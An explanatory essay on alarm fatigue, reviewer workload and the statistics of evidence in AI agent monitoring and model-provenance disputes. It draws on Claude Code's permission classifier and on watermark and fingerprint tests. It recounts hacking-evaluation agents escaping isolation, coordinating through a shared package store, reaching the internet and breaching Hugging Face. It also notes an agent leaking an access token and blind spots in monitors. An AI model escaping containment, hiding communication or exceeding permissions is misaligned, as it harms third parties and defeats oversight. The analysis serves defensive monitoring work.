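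### Why 97% approval proves little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use of Claude Code. It acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show this. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Real users refuse about 30 prompts in 1,000, so most of their refusals must have other reasons, such as a command that is harmless but not what they wanted. If those users went from blocking 14% of dangerous commands, about the share the testers blocked, to blocking all of them, the approval rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, and an operator who watched only that rate would not notice the change.

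As a contrast, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which shows that they don't approve everything they are shown. But users can disagree with a plan about the best way to do a job, and they may reject one to ask for a small change. A prompt to run a routine test gives them much less to disagree with, so they would reject plans more often even if they read both with equal care.

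The tester study is the better evidence for reflexive approval because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. An employer could run a similar check on its own staff with simulated commands that can't take effect. The result would depend on the employees and their work, but unlike the 97% figure, it would measure attention.

### False alarms, volume or rarity

People could respond less to alarms because there are so many, because a high share are false, or because real ones are rare, and most studies let these factors vary together. In the million-action example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 gives the reviewer 16 times as many alarms and also cuts precision from 3.6% to 0.4%. If she then missed more of the real alarms, we couldn't tell whether the higher volume or the lower precision was responsible.

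An experiment could separate them by giving four groups of reviewers different queues:

| Alarms an hour | Share that are real | Real alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 20 | 25% | 5 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 100 | 25% | 25 |

If the volume of alarms makes reviewers miss real ones, both groups with 100 alarms an hour should miss more. If the share of false alarms is the cause, both groups with 5% precision should miss more. If the cause is going too long without seeing a real alarm, the group with one real alarm an hour should do worst, and the two groups with five should do about equally well despite their very different queues.

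When a reviewer sees only alarms, low precision means that real targets are rare among the items reviewed. To distinguish the cry-wolf effect from the low-prevalence effect, the researchers could give identical items to two further groups. They would tell one group that a detector had flagged every item, and the other that the items were randomly selected for routine inspection. Only the first group could lose trust in the detector, so if both groups missed equally many real cases, rarity would be the better explanation.

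To avoid the weaknesses of the tester study, the researchers would also have to give everyone a session of the same length, with one dangerous command planted either early or late, chosen at random. They would need about 106 people at each point to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 17% block rate from a 5% one. The four queues would need about 850 people in total, which is fewer than Anthropic hired, but comparing how much the block rate declined in each queue would take more people.

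Tests of reviewers should also record refusals of harmless commands, because a reviewer, like a detector, has a threshold and may raise it without becoming any worse at telling danger from safety. Suppose reviewers refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session. If they refused only 0.5% late in the session, then in the bell-curve model used earlier for detectors, a higher threshold could explain the whole drop in blocked dangerous commands from 17% to 5%. If they still refused 3%, the distance between their curves for harmless and dangerous commands would have shrunk from about 0.9 standard deviations to 0.2, so they would have become much worse at recognising danger.

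After the late test, the researchers could give some reviewers a rest and tell others, truthfully, that a more precise detector had replaced the old one. The rest should help reviewers who were merely tired, while news of the replacement should help those who had been discounting the old detector's alarms because it was unreliable, even without a rest. If neither change helped, the reviewers had probably formed a habit of dismissing alarms, which would be the strongest evidence for alarm fatigue in the sense that most people fear.

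## What false alarms cost, and ways to reduce the load

Even a reviewer whose attention never slips has to spend time on every false alarm. The detector in the million-action example raises 4,083 alarms a day. If each takes five minutes to investigate, each day's alarms take 340 hours, or about 43 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Agents also run at weekends, so a company whose reviewers each work 225 days a year would need about 70 of them.

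Reviewers spend all but seven of the 340 hours on harmless actions. The company pays for those hours to find the 83 harmful ones, which works out to about four hours of review for each. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, finding one harmful action costs roughly $250, which is well worth paying to prevent the deletion of a production database but not of a temporary file.

The five minutes per alarm is also an assumption. The company would need nine shifts a day at one minute per alarm and 170 at 20 minutes. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that they know of no accepted model for estimating how long a given alarm will take.

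Surveys by security vendors don't fill this gap. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*, reports a survey by the vendor Filigran of 168 people at a trade event. When asked what wastes most of their team's time, 26% chose false positives and low-priority alerts, and 25% chose checking whether risks are real, which is hard to tell apart from the first answer. These percentages don't measure how many hours teams spent on either task.

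### Why backlogs grow

Suppose the company schedules 40 shifts a day instead of 43. Each reviewer can investigate 96 alarms in a shift, so the team handles 3,840 and leaves 243 for the next day, when another 4,083 arrive. If $\lambda$ is the number of alarms that arrive each day and $\mu$ is the team's review capacity, the backlog after $t$ days is:

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

The backlog keeps growing as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$. It reaches 7,290 alarms after 30 days and about 88,700 after a year. If reviewers take the oldest alarm first, an alarm that arrives after 30 days waits almost two days, and one that arrives after a year waits 23 days. Real alarms wait as long as false ones because nobody knows which are real until someone reviews them.

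Having enough reviewers on average doesn't prevent delays, because alarms arrive irregularly and reviewers can't save spare time from a quiet hour for a busy one. If one reviewer handles alarms that arrive at random, and investigation times vary randomly around an average of five minutes, queueing theory gives an average wait of $5\rho/(1-\rho)$ minutes before an investigation starts, where $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use.

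| Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Alerts wait less time when reviewers share a queue, but waits still grow without limit as the workload approaches the team's full capacity. A team of 43 would be working at 99% of capacity.

Clustered attacks make the delays worse. In the earlier example of a month with one attack, the detector raised about 6,500 alarms on the day of the attack and 4,000 on each quiet day. A team that can handle 4,128 alarms a day would end the attack day with about 2,350 outstanding. It could clear only 128 of these on each quiet day, so catching up would take more than two weeks.

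In practice, a backlog of alarms eventually stops growing because people stop investigating. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts write blanket suppression rules, skim alarms by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools provide. They then miss some real incidents that the detector caught.

### Interrupted work and bypassed checks

When an alarm blocks an action or triggers a permission request, users bear part of the burden. Anthropic says Claude Code's permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Answering a hundred prompts at ten seconds each takes only about 17 minutes, but an agent that asks for permission just after its user has gone to lunch may wait an hour for an answer.

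The company reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This probably overstates the benefit of removing prompts, since people who adopt auto mode may already be the heaviest users of agents. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

Users can also remove prompts themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions that can start programs and change files) run without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same because such a program can do almost anything a shell command can. These appear to be shares of all active users, and if so, nearly everyone who wrote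 a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Other workarounds were common. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

These figures are better evidence than a survey of opinions because they record what people did, but they don't show why. A developer who runs an agent on a disposable test machine has little reason to want prompts. Anthropic also published the figures to argue for auto mode. Still, prompts can't do much good in the quarter of sessions that start without them.

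Suppose a quarter of the actions in the million-action example bypassed the detector, and these were as likely to be harmful as the rest. The detector would catch about 62 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 83, adding 21 misses to the 17 that occurred when it checked every action. Alarms would also fall by a quarter, so a manager who watched only the workload would think things had improved.

Auto mode partly undoes these workarounds. While it is on, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Narrower rules still apply, so the commands they allow skip the classifier.

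### Grouping related alarms

A reviewer who knows that 200 alarms have the same cause can deal with them all in one decision. Software that grouped alarms by contractor might have let reviewers at the supercomputing centre deal with the 2.7 million alarms from security tests by asking a few questions of the people who had commissioned the tests.

Ndichu and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, DeepCASE. A neural network examines the events that came before each alarm and learns which matter. The system then groups alarms with similar histories, and an analyst labels each group instead of each alarm. In a test that included real company data, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. The same reduction in the million-action example would leave about 390 alarms a day, or four shifts' work. A newly installed system would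 save less work at first because it would have no labelled groups.

Grouping alarms can lead an analyst to miss a real one among harmless ones. Suppose a company's backup program sets off 200 alarms, one of them because a thief is copying files through the program's account. An analyst who opens five at random has a 2.5% chance of picking the theft. If those five look harmless and the analyst closes the group, the real alarm is dismissed too. Smaller groups reduce this risk, but reviewing them all takes longer.

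The evidence is weaker for systems that try to reconstruct a whole attack from scattered alarms. None of the 30 studies of these systems in the survey used evidence from live operations, and nine of the 11 it describes in detail relied on the same family of American military test data. One system, DEPCOMM, shrank its records of what programs had done by 97.5% and still detected the attacks in its tests, but such summaries can hide rare attack paths, according to the survey.

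### Risk-based alerting

Security teams can also rank alarms by what else is happening on the same machine. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be too ordinary to investigate. If all three occur on one computer within a day, someone may have infected it and started copying data out. Risk-based alerting, which practitioners have used since about 2018, adds up such signals and triggers a review only when the total is high.

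One company that used it said its "true positive rate", by which it probably meant precision, rose from 7% to 33%. Another said its alarms fell by 80%. Uetz and colleagues ran what they call the first systematic test. They scored each alarm on five signals and ranked the alarms by a weighted average of the scores, so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. The table gives each signal's average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) across eight sets of alarms, using the best time window for that signal. Random ranking would score 0.5.

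| Signal | What raises the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | The rule's author rated the event as serious | 0.72 |
| **Accumulation** | Many alarms from one machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| **Variety** | Several different rules triggered within an hour | 0.87 |
| **Rarity** | Few alarms of the same type that day | 0.48 |
| **Irregularity** | Alarms of the same type don't recur on a schedule | 0.57 |
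| **Weighted average of all five** | | 0.92 |

The researchers tested the combination on each set of alarms using weights chosen from the other seven, to avoid overstating how well it works. Rarity and irregularity on their own did no better than chance, which fits the earlier argument that unusual events are often harmless.

The practical benefit was largest where real alarms were scarce. One set had 44 real alarms among 9,186, and the combination placed 43 of them in the top tenth of the list. Ranking by severity alone would have placed about 29 there. Another set had 51 real alarms among 1,819. The combination placed 50 of them in the top tenth, and severity alone would have placed about eight. But even a perfect ranking can't raise precision more than tenfold when analysts read a tenth of the alarms. In the first set, precision rose from 0.5% to 4.7%, so an analyst reading the top tenth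 would still find about 20 false alarms for each real one.

Real operations may be harder still. The researchers left out one available set of 130,000 alarms because only two came from an attack, too few to give stable results. This was statistically sound, but it removed the set whose precision was closest to the 0.01% at the supercomputing centre. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company, and the researchers simulated the attack in it. The others came from test networks with simulated users.

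Much of the improvement also depends on waiting. The best version uses alarms that arrive after the one it is scoring, so with a one-hour window it can't give a final score for 30 minutes. When the researchers used only earlier alarms, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity. They consider this drop manageable for a centre that needs immediate rankings, which seems generous. A company could instead review the most severe alarms at once and rank the rest later.

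Risk-based alerting is most likely to miss an attack that causes only one alarm, as one attack at the supercomputing centre did. A single alarm scores nothing for accumulation or variety, which together made up about two thirds of the weighting, so it may rank too low on the list for anyone to read it.

The study also involved no analysts, so it doesn't resolve the question about fatigue in its title. It does give good reason to think that ranking can help a team find more attacks in the same time. The researchers call for studies with real analysts, and note that people who distrust a ranking may check the bottom of the list anyway.

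### Suppression rules

A suppression rule tells a detector to ignore a pattern that has proved harmless, such as a nightly backup. If the backup caused 1,500 of the 4,000 daily false alarms in the million-action example, one rule would save 125 hours of review a day. But if two of the 83 harmful actions the detector catches also fit the pattern, the rule would make the detector miss them. It would then be worthwhile only if a miss is less than 750 times as bad as a false alarm. The earlier examples assumed 1,000 times, so under that assumption the rule would do more harm than good. The company could easily write the rule without knowing about those two actions.

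Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied what happens to such exceptions after someone adds them. They analysed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a widely used public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Their program compared successive versions of each rule and counted a change as a suppression if it added exceptions without widening what the rule looked for.

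| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| **Changes that added exceptions** | 1,642 |
| **Changes that withdrew exceptions** | 304 |
| **Rules that ended up narrower** | 481 |
| **Rules that ended up wider** | 37 |
| **Exceptions still in force after three years** | 86.7% |

The last figure is a statistical estimate that allows for exceptions too recent to have lasted three years. Of the exceptions that maintainers removed, 76% lasted no more than a year.

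One rule detects programs that handle Windows' backup copies of files, which both backup software and ransomware do. It gained 27 exceptions, of which 24 were still in force when the study ended. Maintainers had only changed the spelling of the other three. One change exempted whole folders of installed programs, with a comment that users should replace the folders with the specific programs they run. That exemption stayed unchanged for three and a half years, and organisations that download the rule also get the exemption.

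Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because they remove the alarms that would have made somebody reconsider them, which is plausible, though the data don't prove it. They also found no sign that maintainers took more care when a rule was the collection's only one for a type of attack. In those cases, 63 of 71 exceptions were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 where other rules covered the same attack. The first group was small enough that the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

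An exception for harmless software should last as long as people use the software, so persistence isn't necessarily a fault. The study observed no alarms or attacks, so it can't show how many real events the exceptions hid. A company that tunes rules for its own network might review them more often than SigmaHQ's maintainers, who serve many networks at once. The counts are approximate. One author checked 120 changes by hand and couldn't classify 27 of them. About 83% of the suppressions that the author could judge were genuine.

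The researchers recommend giving exceptions an expiry or review date. They would first review broad exceptions that an intruder could exploit without special privileges. These make up about 12% of the exceptions based on file locations. An operator can also keep recording suppressed events and investigate a few at random. In the backup example, checking 20 of the 1,500 events each day would take 100 minutes and find a harmful action about once every five or six weeks.

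The rules that Claude Code users write to avoid prompts are also suppression rules. A user who clicks "don't ask again" mid-task may have even less reason to revisit the decision than a maintainer whose changes are public.

### Triage by AI

An AI system can investigate alarms before a person does and dismiss those it considers false. Like any later stage of a cascade, it can add misses but can't catch harmful actions that earlier stages missed. Ndichu and colleagues say that production systems typically aim to dismiss fewer than 2% of real alarms. Suppose a system dismisses 2% of the real alarms and 95% of the false ones. The day's 4,083 alarms shrink to about 281, of which 81 are real, and three reviewers can investigate them all, but about two more harmful actions are missed each day.

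Few studies show that AI triage performs this well in ordinary use. Of the survey's 87 core studies, only nine used evidence from real security operations. Four of those share authors with the survey, and colleagues with no stake in these papers rated them. One of the nine reported 53% fewer false positives in a company's logs but didn't follow the system over time. Only one of the 87 tested its method in more than one environment. A system might learn at one company that a certain computer is always harmless because it runs security scans, which would be useless or dangerous knowledge elsewhere.

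Many of these systems learn from analysts' past decisions, including those that tired analysts made. If analysts have been closing real alarms of a certain type without reading them, the system may learn to close them too. Retraining on the new decisions could then reinforce the mistake, because analysts would see fewer alarms of that type.

Most of the evidence for language models is about helping analysts, not replacing them. In a Microsoft trial with 149 novices, those who used the company's security assistant worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate. However, Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and participants knew whether they had the assistant. In another study, 45 analysts at one organisation put 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months, mostly for help understanding commands and writing text.

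An assistant saves time only if its answers are quick to check. The survey proposes measuring this as a ratio:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T_{\text{manual}}}{T_{\text{AI}} + T_{\text{checking}} + T_{\text{switching}} + T_{\text{remaining work}}}$$

Suppose an analyst takes five minutes to handle an alarm by hand. With an assistant, the analyst waits half a minute for an answer, then spends two minutes checking it, half a minute switching between programs and one minute finishing the case. That adds up to four minutes, so the day's alarms take 272 hours instead of 340. If checking takes four minutes, the total rises to six, which is slower than working by hand. Analysts could save time by not checking, but they would then miss every real alarm that the assistant wrongly dismissed. In Filigran's survey, only 8% of respondents said they would trust AI to make security decisions without human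 approval.

Uetz and colleagues argue that methods that need more computation, such as language models, should have to outperform their simple ranking method, which scored an average of 413 alarms a second on a single processor thread of a desktop computer. This is a sensible test for any company considering AI triage to run on its own past alarms.

### Alarms before the Hugging Face breach

Fewer alarms help only if people respond well to those that remain. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report describes what its staff noticed beforehand.

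Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared store of software packages as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

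Heavy traffic from agents made the software store unavailable on 4 July, and another alarm followed the next day. This time responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents found another way onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the breach a day later.

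Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff reviewed the June alarm and correctly traced it to a hacking test, but the company failed to act on it. Because a hacking test is an obvious explanation for activity that looks like hacking, knowing the source may have made the activity seem less dangerous than it was.

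The information was also scattered, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Grouping the May observations with the June alarm might have made the pattern clearer, but a rule suppressing alarms from evaluation traffic could have removed the June alarm.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Whether the June decision was reasonable at the time depends partly on how many similar alarms had come from evaluations that were working as intended, and partly on what a pause would have cost. If stopping an evaluation costs $50,000 and a breach costs $10 million (both invented figures), stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that it prevents a breach is above 0.5%.

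CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now plans to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. That could shorten a delay like the one between the breach and its discovery on 19 July. It would have made less difference on 27 June, when staff already had the alarm and needed a clear rule for when an evaluation must stop.

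## How much an alarm proves

Dismissing an employee or suing a competitor requires much stronger evidence than pausing an evaluation. An alarm's contribution to that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if the event is harmful than if it is harmless:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1-\text{miss rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Claude Code's classifier has a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, so the ratio is 0.83 divided by 0.004, or about 208. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of harm after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the odds are 1 to 9,999 before the alarm and 208 to 9,999 after it, which is the same 2% probability as in the million-action example.

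The table also includes the classifier's fast filter, which has a likelihood ratio of only 11.

| Probability of harm before the alarm | After an alarm from the filter alone | After an alarm from filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10,000** | 0.1% | 2% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 1% | 17% |
| **1 in 200** | 5% | 51% |
| **1 in 100** | 10% | 68% |
| **1 in 12** | 50% | 95% |

Even with the full classifier, the prior probability (before the alarm) must be about 8% for the probability after the alarm to reach 95%. An investigator might have a prior that high if, say, somebody had posted the company's passwords online that morning. But the alarm can't be one of the reasons for the high prior, because the investigator would then be counting it twice.

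The ratio of 208 is an estimate, and it could be as low as about 130 or as high as about 310 if both error rates lie at the ends of their confidence intervals. It also applies only to cases like those Anthropic tested. On the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, the classifier blocked 19.0% of unsafe actions and 19.8% of safe ones, a ratio just below 1, so an alarm on those requests was no evidence of harm.

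The likelihood ratio also changes if the evidence is that a session contained an alarm, rather than that a particular action raised one. If false alarms are independent, a session with 200 harmless checks has a 55% chance of at least one, so the ratio for such a session can't exceed 1.8.

The absence of an alarm also changes the odds of harm, dividing them by about six, because the classifier stays silent on 17% of harmful actions and 99.6% of harmless ones. If an investigator thought an action was as likely harmful as not and the classifier then raised no alarm, they should still put the probability of harm at about 15%.

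### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose a company knows that one of its 5,000 employees has used an AI agent to leak code. It runs a detector with the same two error rates, this time per person, over everyone's activity for the past month. The detector flags an engineer. Her manager reasons that only 0.4% of innocent employees would set off the alarm, so she is 99.6% likely to be guilty.

This is the prosecutor's fallacy. The manager has mistaken the probability of an alarm if the engineer is innocent for the probability that she is innocent given the alarm. The detector should flag about 20 of the 4,999 innocent employees, and it has an 83% chance of flagging the guilty one. If nothing else distinguishes the engineer from the others, the probability that she is the leaker is about 4%.

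The alarm has raised the probability of her guilt from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 25, so her lawyer would make the opposite mistake by arguing that an alarm shared with 20 innocent people is worthless. If reliable access records then show that only eight employees, including her, could have opened the leaked code, the probability rises to 97%.

Access to the code is good evidence against a suspect because it excludes nearly everyone else. Investigators who search her history after the alarm will probably find something odd, such as late-night logins, but they should check how many innocent colleagues also log in late. If half of them do, her late logins can at most double the odds that she is guilty.

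Even if a 97% probability of guilt is correct, about three in every hundred people accused on such evidence would be innocent. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argue that statistical evidence alone should not be enough to convict someone.

### When a second alarm adds little

If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, the investigator can multiply the odds by 208 again. The combined ratio of about 43,000 raises a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to 81%.

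If the errors are related, the second alarm multiplies the odds by a different ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{second alarm} \mid \text{first alarm, harmful})}{P(\text{second alarm} \mid \text{first alarm, harmless})}$$

Suppose the second detector catches 83% of the harmful actions that the first one flags, but also flags half of the first one's false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.83 / 0.5, or about 1.7, so when both detectors flag an action, the probability of harm rises only from 2% to 3.3%. A second copy of the same detector would leave the probability at 2%.

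The two checks inside Claude Code's classifier share a blind spot of this kind, because neither reads the output of the agent's tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel the oldest job on a cluster. The agent looks up the job's number and sends a command to delete it. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't tell whether the agent found such a number or made it up, so both checks might flag this harmless command for the same reason. An investigator could compare the number with the cluster's own records, which neither check reads.

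The classifier's ratio of 208 already reflects both checks. The filter contributes a factor of 11, and confirmation by the reasoning step contributes a further factor of 19. Multiplying 208 by 11 because the filter also raised a flag would count the filter twice.

Claude Code's separate detector for planted instructions provides better corroboration because it checks tool output, which the classifier does not process. Anthropic argues that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either alone. Both could still raise a false alarm at once, for instance when a security engineer tests an agent's defences with a harmless imitation of an attack.

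### From a record to a culprit

Suppose a nightly check finds that the hash of a company's model weights no longer matches the approved one, and the log shows that an agent running under an engineer's account replaced the file. An investigator might report that the engineer sabotaged the model. That claim combines a record (the file's hash differs), an inference (somebody attacked the model) and an attribution (the engineer did it), and each needs its own evidence.

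To rely on the record, the company has to show that the check read the right file, the approved hash was up to date, the clock was correct and the log is intact. The best proof that the log is intact is a copy of its latest hash that reached a separate system soon after 02:14, before anyone had a reason to alter the entry. Without that copy, the company needs evidence about who could write to the log or delete from it.

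Faulty software can write false entries even to an intact log, so Lawal and colleagues want prosecutors who rely on a system's output to disclose its known bugs, its update history and any remote access to it. They also distinguish recordings of human action from results that software generates itself. A login entry is mostly a recording, but an anomaly score of 0.93 is generated by the detector, so anyone who relies on the score also needs the detector's error rates.

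Before inferring an attack, investigators have to rule out harmless explanations, such as a scheduled release or quantization. They can then look for evidence that would be much more likely in an attack than in a harmless change. If the new weights behave like the old ones except when a prompt contains a strange phrase, a backdoor is a more plausible explanation than quantization.

Attribution is particularly difficult with AI agents. Somebody may have stolen the engineer's password, as with any account, but the agent may also have done something she didn't want. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager to finish a task, misunderstands what its command will affect, is following planted instructions, or is pursuing a goal of its own. The user is not at fault in any of these cases, except perhaps for giving vague instructions. In one incident at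 Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A log that recorded only the account and the command would have made the engineer look responsible.

Investigators therefore need the whole transcript, including the tool output, to see whether she asked for the change. They also need login and device records to see whether she was the one typing.

Each doubt lowers the probability that the engineer attacked the model. Suppose the record is 99.9% certain, an attack is 68% likely given the record, and the engineer is 80% likely to be responsible given an attack. The probability that she attacked the model is the product of the three, or 54%.

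### What a watermark test proves

Claims that one company stole another's model are especially hard to prove, because the accuser rarely has the suspect's training records. The usual evidence is either a watermark, which is a secret signal the owner trained into the model, or a fingerprint, which is a distinctive feature the model already had.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) gives a simple example of a watermark test. The owner trains a classifier with ten possible answers to give secret answers to 50 unusual inputs, called triggers. An unrelated model should match each secret answer about one time in ten, so it should match about five of the 50. The test result is a p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would match at least as many as the suspect did. For 14 matches:

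$$p = \sum_{k=14}^{50} \binom{50}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{50-k} \approx 0.029\%$$

The researchers checked this calculation with 36,000 trials per dataset without the watermark they were testing for. About five trials (0.014%) reached 14 matches on images of handwritten digits, and about fifteen (0.042%) did on images of clothing. Both counts are close enough to the ten or so that the formula predicts.

The p-value is a false-alarm rate, so reading it as a 0.029% chance that the suspect model is not a copy would repeat the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose the owner tests 10,000 public models, one of which is a stolen copy, and the test catches 90% of copies. The test will also flag about three unrelated models, so the probability that a flagged model is the stolen one is about 24%.

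The p-value also doesn't reflect how often stolen models reach 14 matches. If thieves usually retrain a model enough to erase the watermark, so that only 1% of stolen copies reach that count, the likelihood ratio falls from about 3,100 to 34.

If the suspect model matches all 50 triggers, the p-value is $10^{-50}$, and coincidence is no longer a serious possibility. But the match could still have an innocent explanation, such as mixed-up files or triggers that leaked into public training data. If one unrelated model in 1,000 would match all 50 for such a reason, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, however small the p-value is.

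The calculation also assumes that the 50 answers are independent. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) warns that similar questions can produce overlapping answers, so a test may count the same evidence several times. If the 50 triggers were really 25 pairs that always got the same result, the 14 matches would count as seven out of 25. An unrelated model has almost a 1% chance of matching at least seven, about 33 times the stated p-value.

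Researchers often can't calculate the chance of an accidental match in text, so they have to measure it. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) found no false matches in 100 control answers from each of three models. It used an upper limit on the false-match rate, calculated separately for each model, rather than treating the rate as zero. The resulting test requires 22 matches in 100 answers. Combining the 300 control answers would have reduced the limit to about a third, but only by assuming that all three models had the same rate.

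### Tests that compare weights

When both models' weights are available, an accuser can test whether the models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model's hidden units, which compute its intermediate results, have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Developers start training from random weights, so unit 17 in one model should be no more like unit 17 in an unrelated model than like any other unit in that model. If units in the same positions do match, the models probably started from the same weights.

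One version of the test repeatedly shuffles the units of one model and measures its similarity to the other model before and after each shuffle. If the similarity is higher in the original order than in any of 999 shuffled orders, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. A faster version can give much smaller p-values. Among 210 pairs of models, the researchers correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even when a developer had trained one of the models on another 750 billion tokens.

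This p-value is exact if its assumptions about training hold, but a small value means only that the two models probably didn't start from separate random weights. The first may derive from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third model that anyone could download. The test also treats a model as independent if its developer trained it from scratch on another model's answers, which the other model's owner might well call theft. A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues developed a version that resists this, but its p-values are no longer guaranteed.

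*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that gives exact p-values without access to the suspect model's weights. The test looks for a correlation between the suspect model's output and the order of the training examples used for the owner's model. If the owner shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation. If the owner ordered them by date or difficulty instead, the p-values are no longer guaranteed to be exact.

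### The Pangu accusation

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention matrices, the parts of a model that relate words to each other. They then compared models by how this spread changed from layer to layer. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a publicly documented common origin also had very similar patterns.

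Huawei's research lab denied the accusation, saying that Pangu was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The company also said that any open-source components were properly licensed and marked, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, which adds that the accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

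Yoon and colleagues also found similar patterns in another set of matrices. They called the probability of this arising independently "extremely low" and took it as compelling evidence that Pangu derived from Qwen. The engineer's manager reasoned the same way. The conclusion might still be right, but that depends on how often unrelated models look this similar and how plausible copying was beforehand.

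A comparison of twelve models is too small to establish that the first of these is rare. Twelve models form 66 pairs, which leaves at most 65 to compare with this one. Even if all 65 were unrelated, independent and less similar, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6% by the rule of three, and the likelihood ratio as low as 22. With a ratio of 22, a reader who had thought copying 5% likely would put it at about 53%. The true ratio could be much higher.

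An ordinary p-value for the correlation doesn't help either, because it tests whether the two patterns are correlated at all. For two models with 48 layers, a correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.0003 if the layers are independent, but 0.5 was typical of the models in the comparison.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared several fingerprints and found that one labelled "PDF" gave high similarity scores even to independently developed models. This appears to be Yoon and colleagues' parameter distribution fingerprinting. The 2026 paper promotes a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

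*modelDNA* (2026) says that no neutral party could rerun the Pangu figures. It presents a tool designed to treat a false accusation as worse than a missed copy. The tool prints the range of scores for unrelated models beside each result and gives no verdict in doubtful cases. This would make an accuser's argument easier to check, but it wouldn't supply the prior probability that a model was copied.

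Similar output is weaker evidence than similar weights that two models are related. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers. With the threshold set so that both error rates are 7.3%, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 13. One model that a vendor markets as its own was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are. That is much stronger evidence than a match at the threshold, but it doesn't show how the resemblance arose or whether the vendor had permission. The method can also miss a known relationship. A model that Nvidia openly built from Meta's Llama was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

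### When the accuser cheats

All these calculations assume that the accuser prepared the test honestly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) that a dishonest accuser can choose triggers to which many unrelated models will give the same answers, because independently trained models often make the same mistakes. The false-alarm rate then approaches the rate at which real copies pass, and the likelihood ratio approaches 1.

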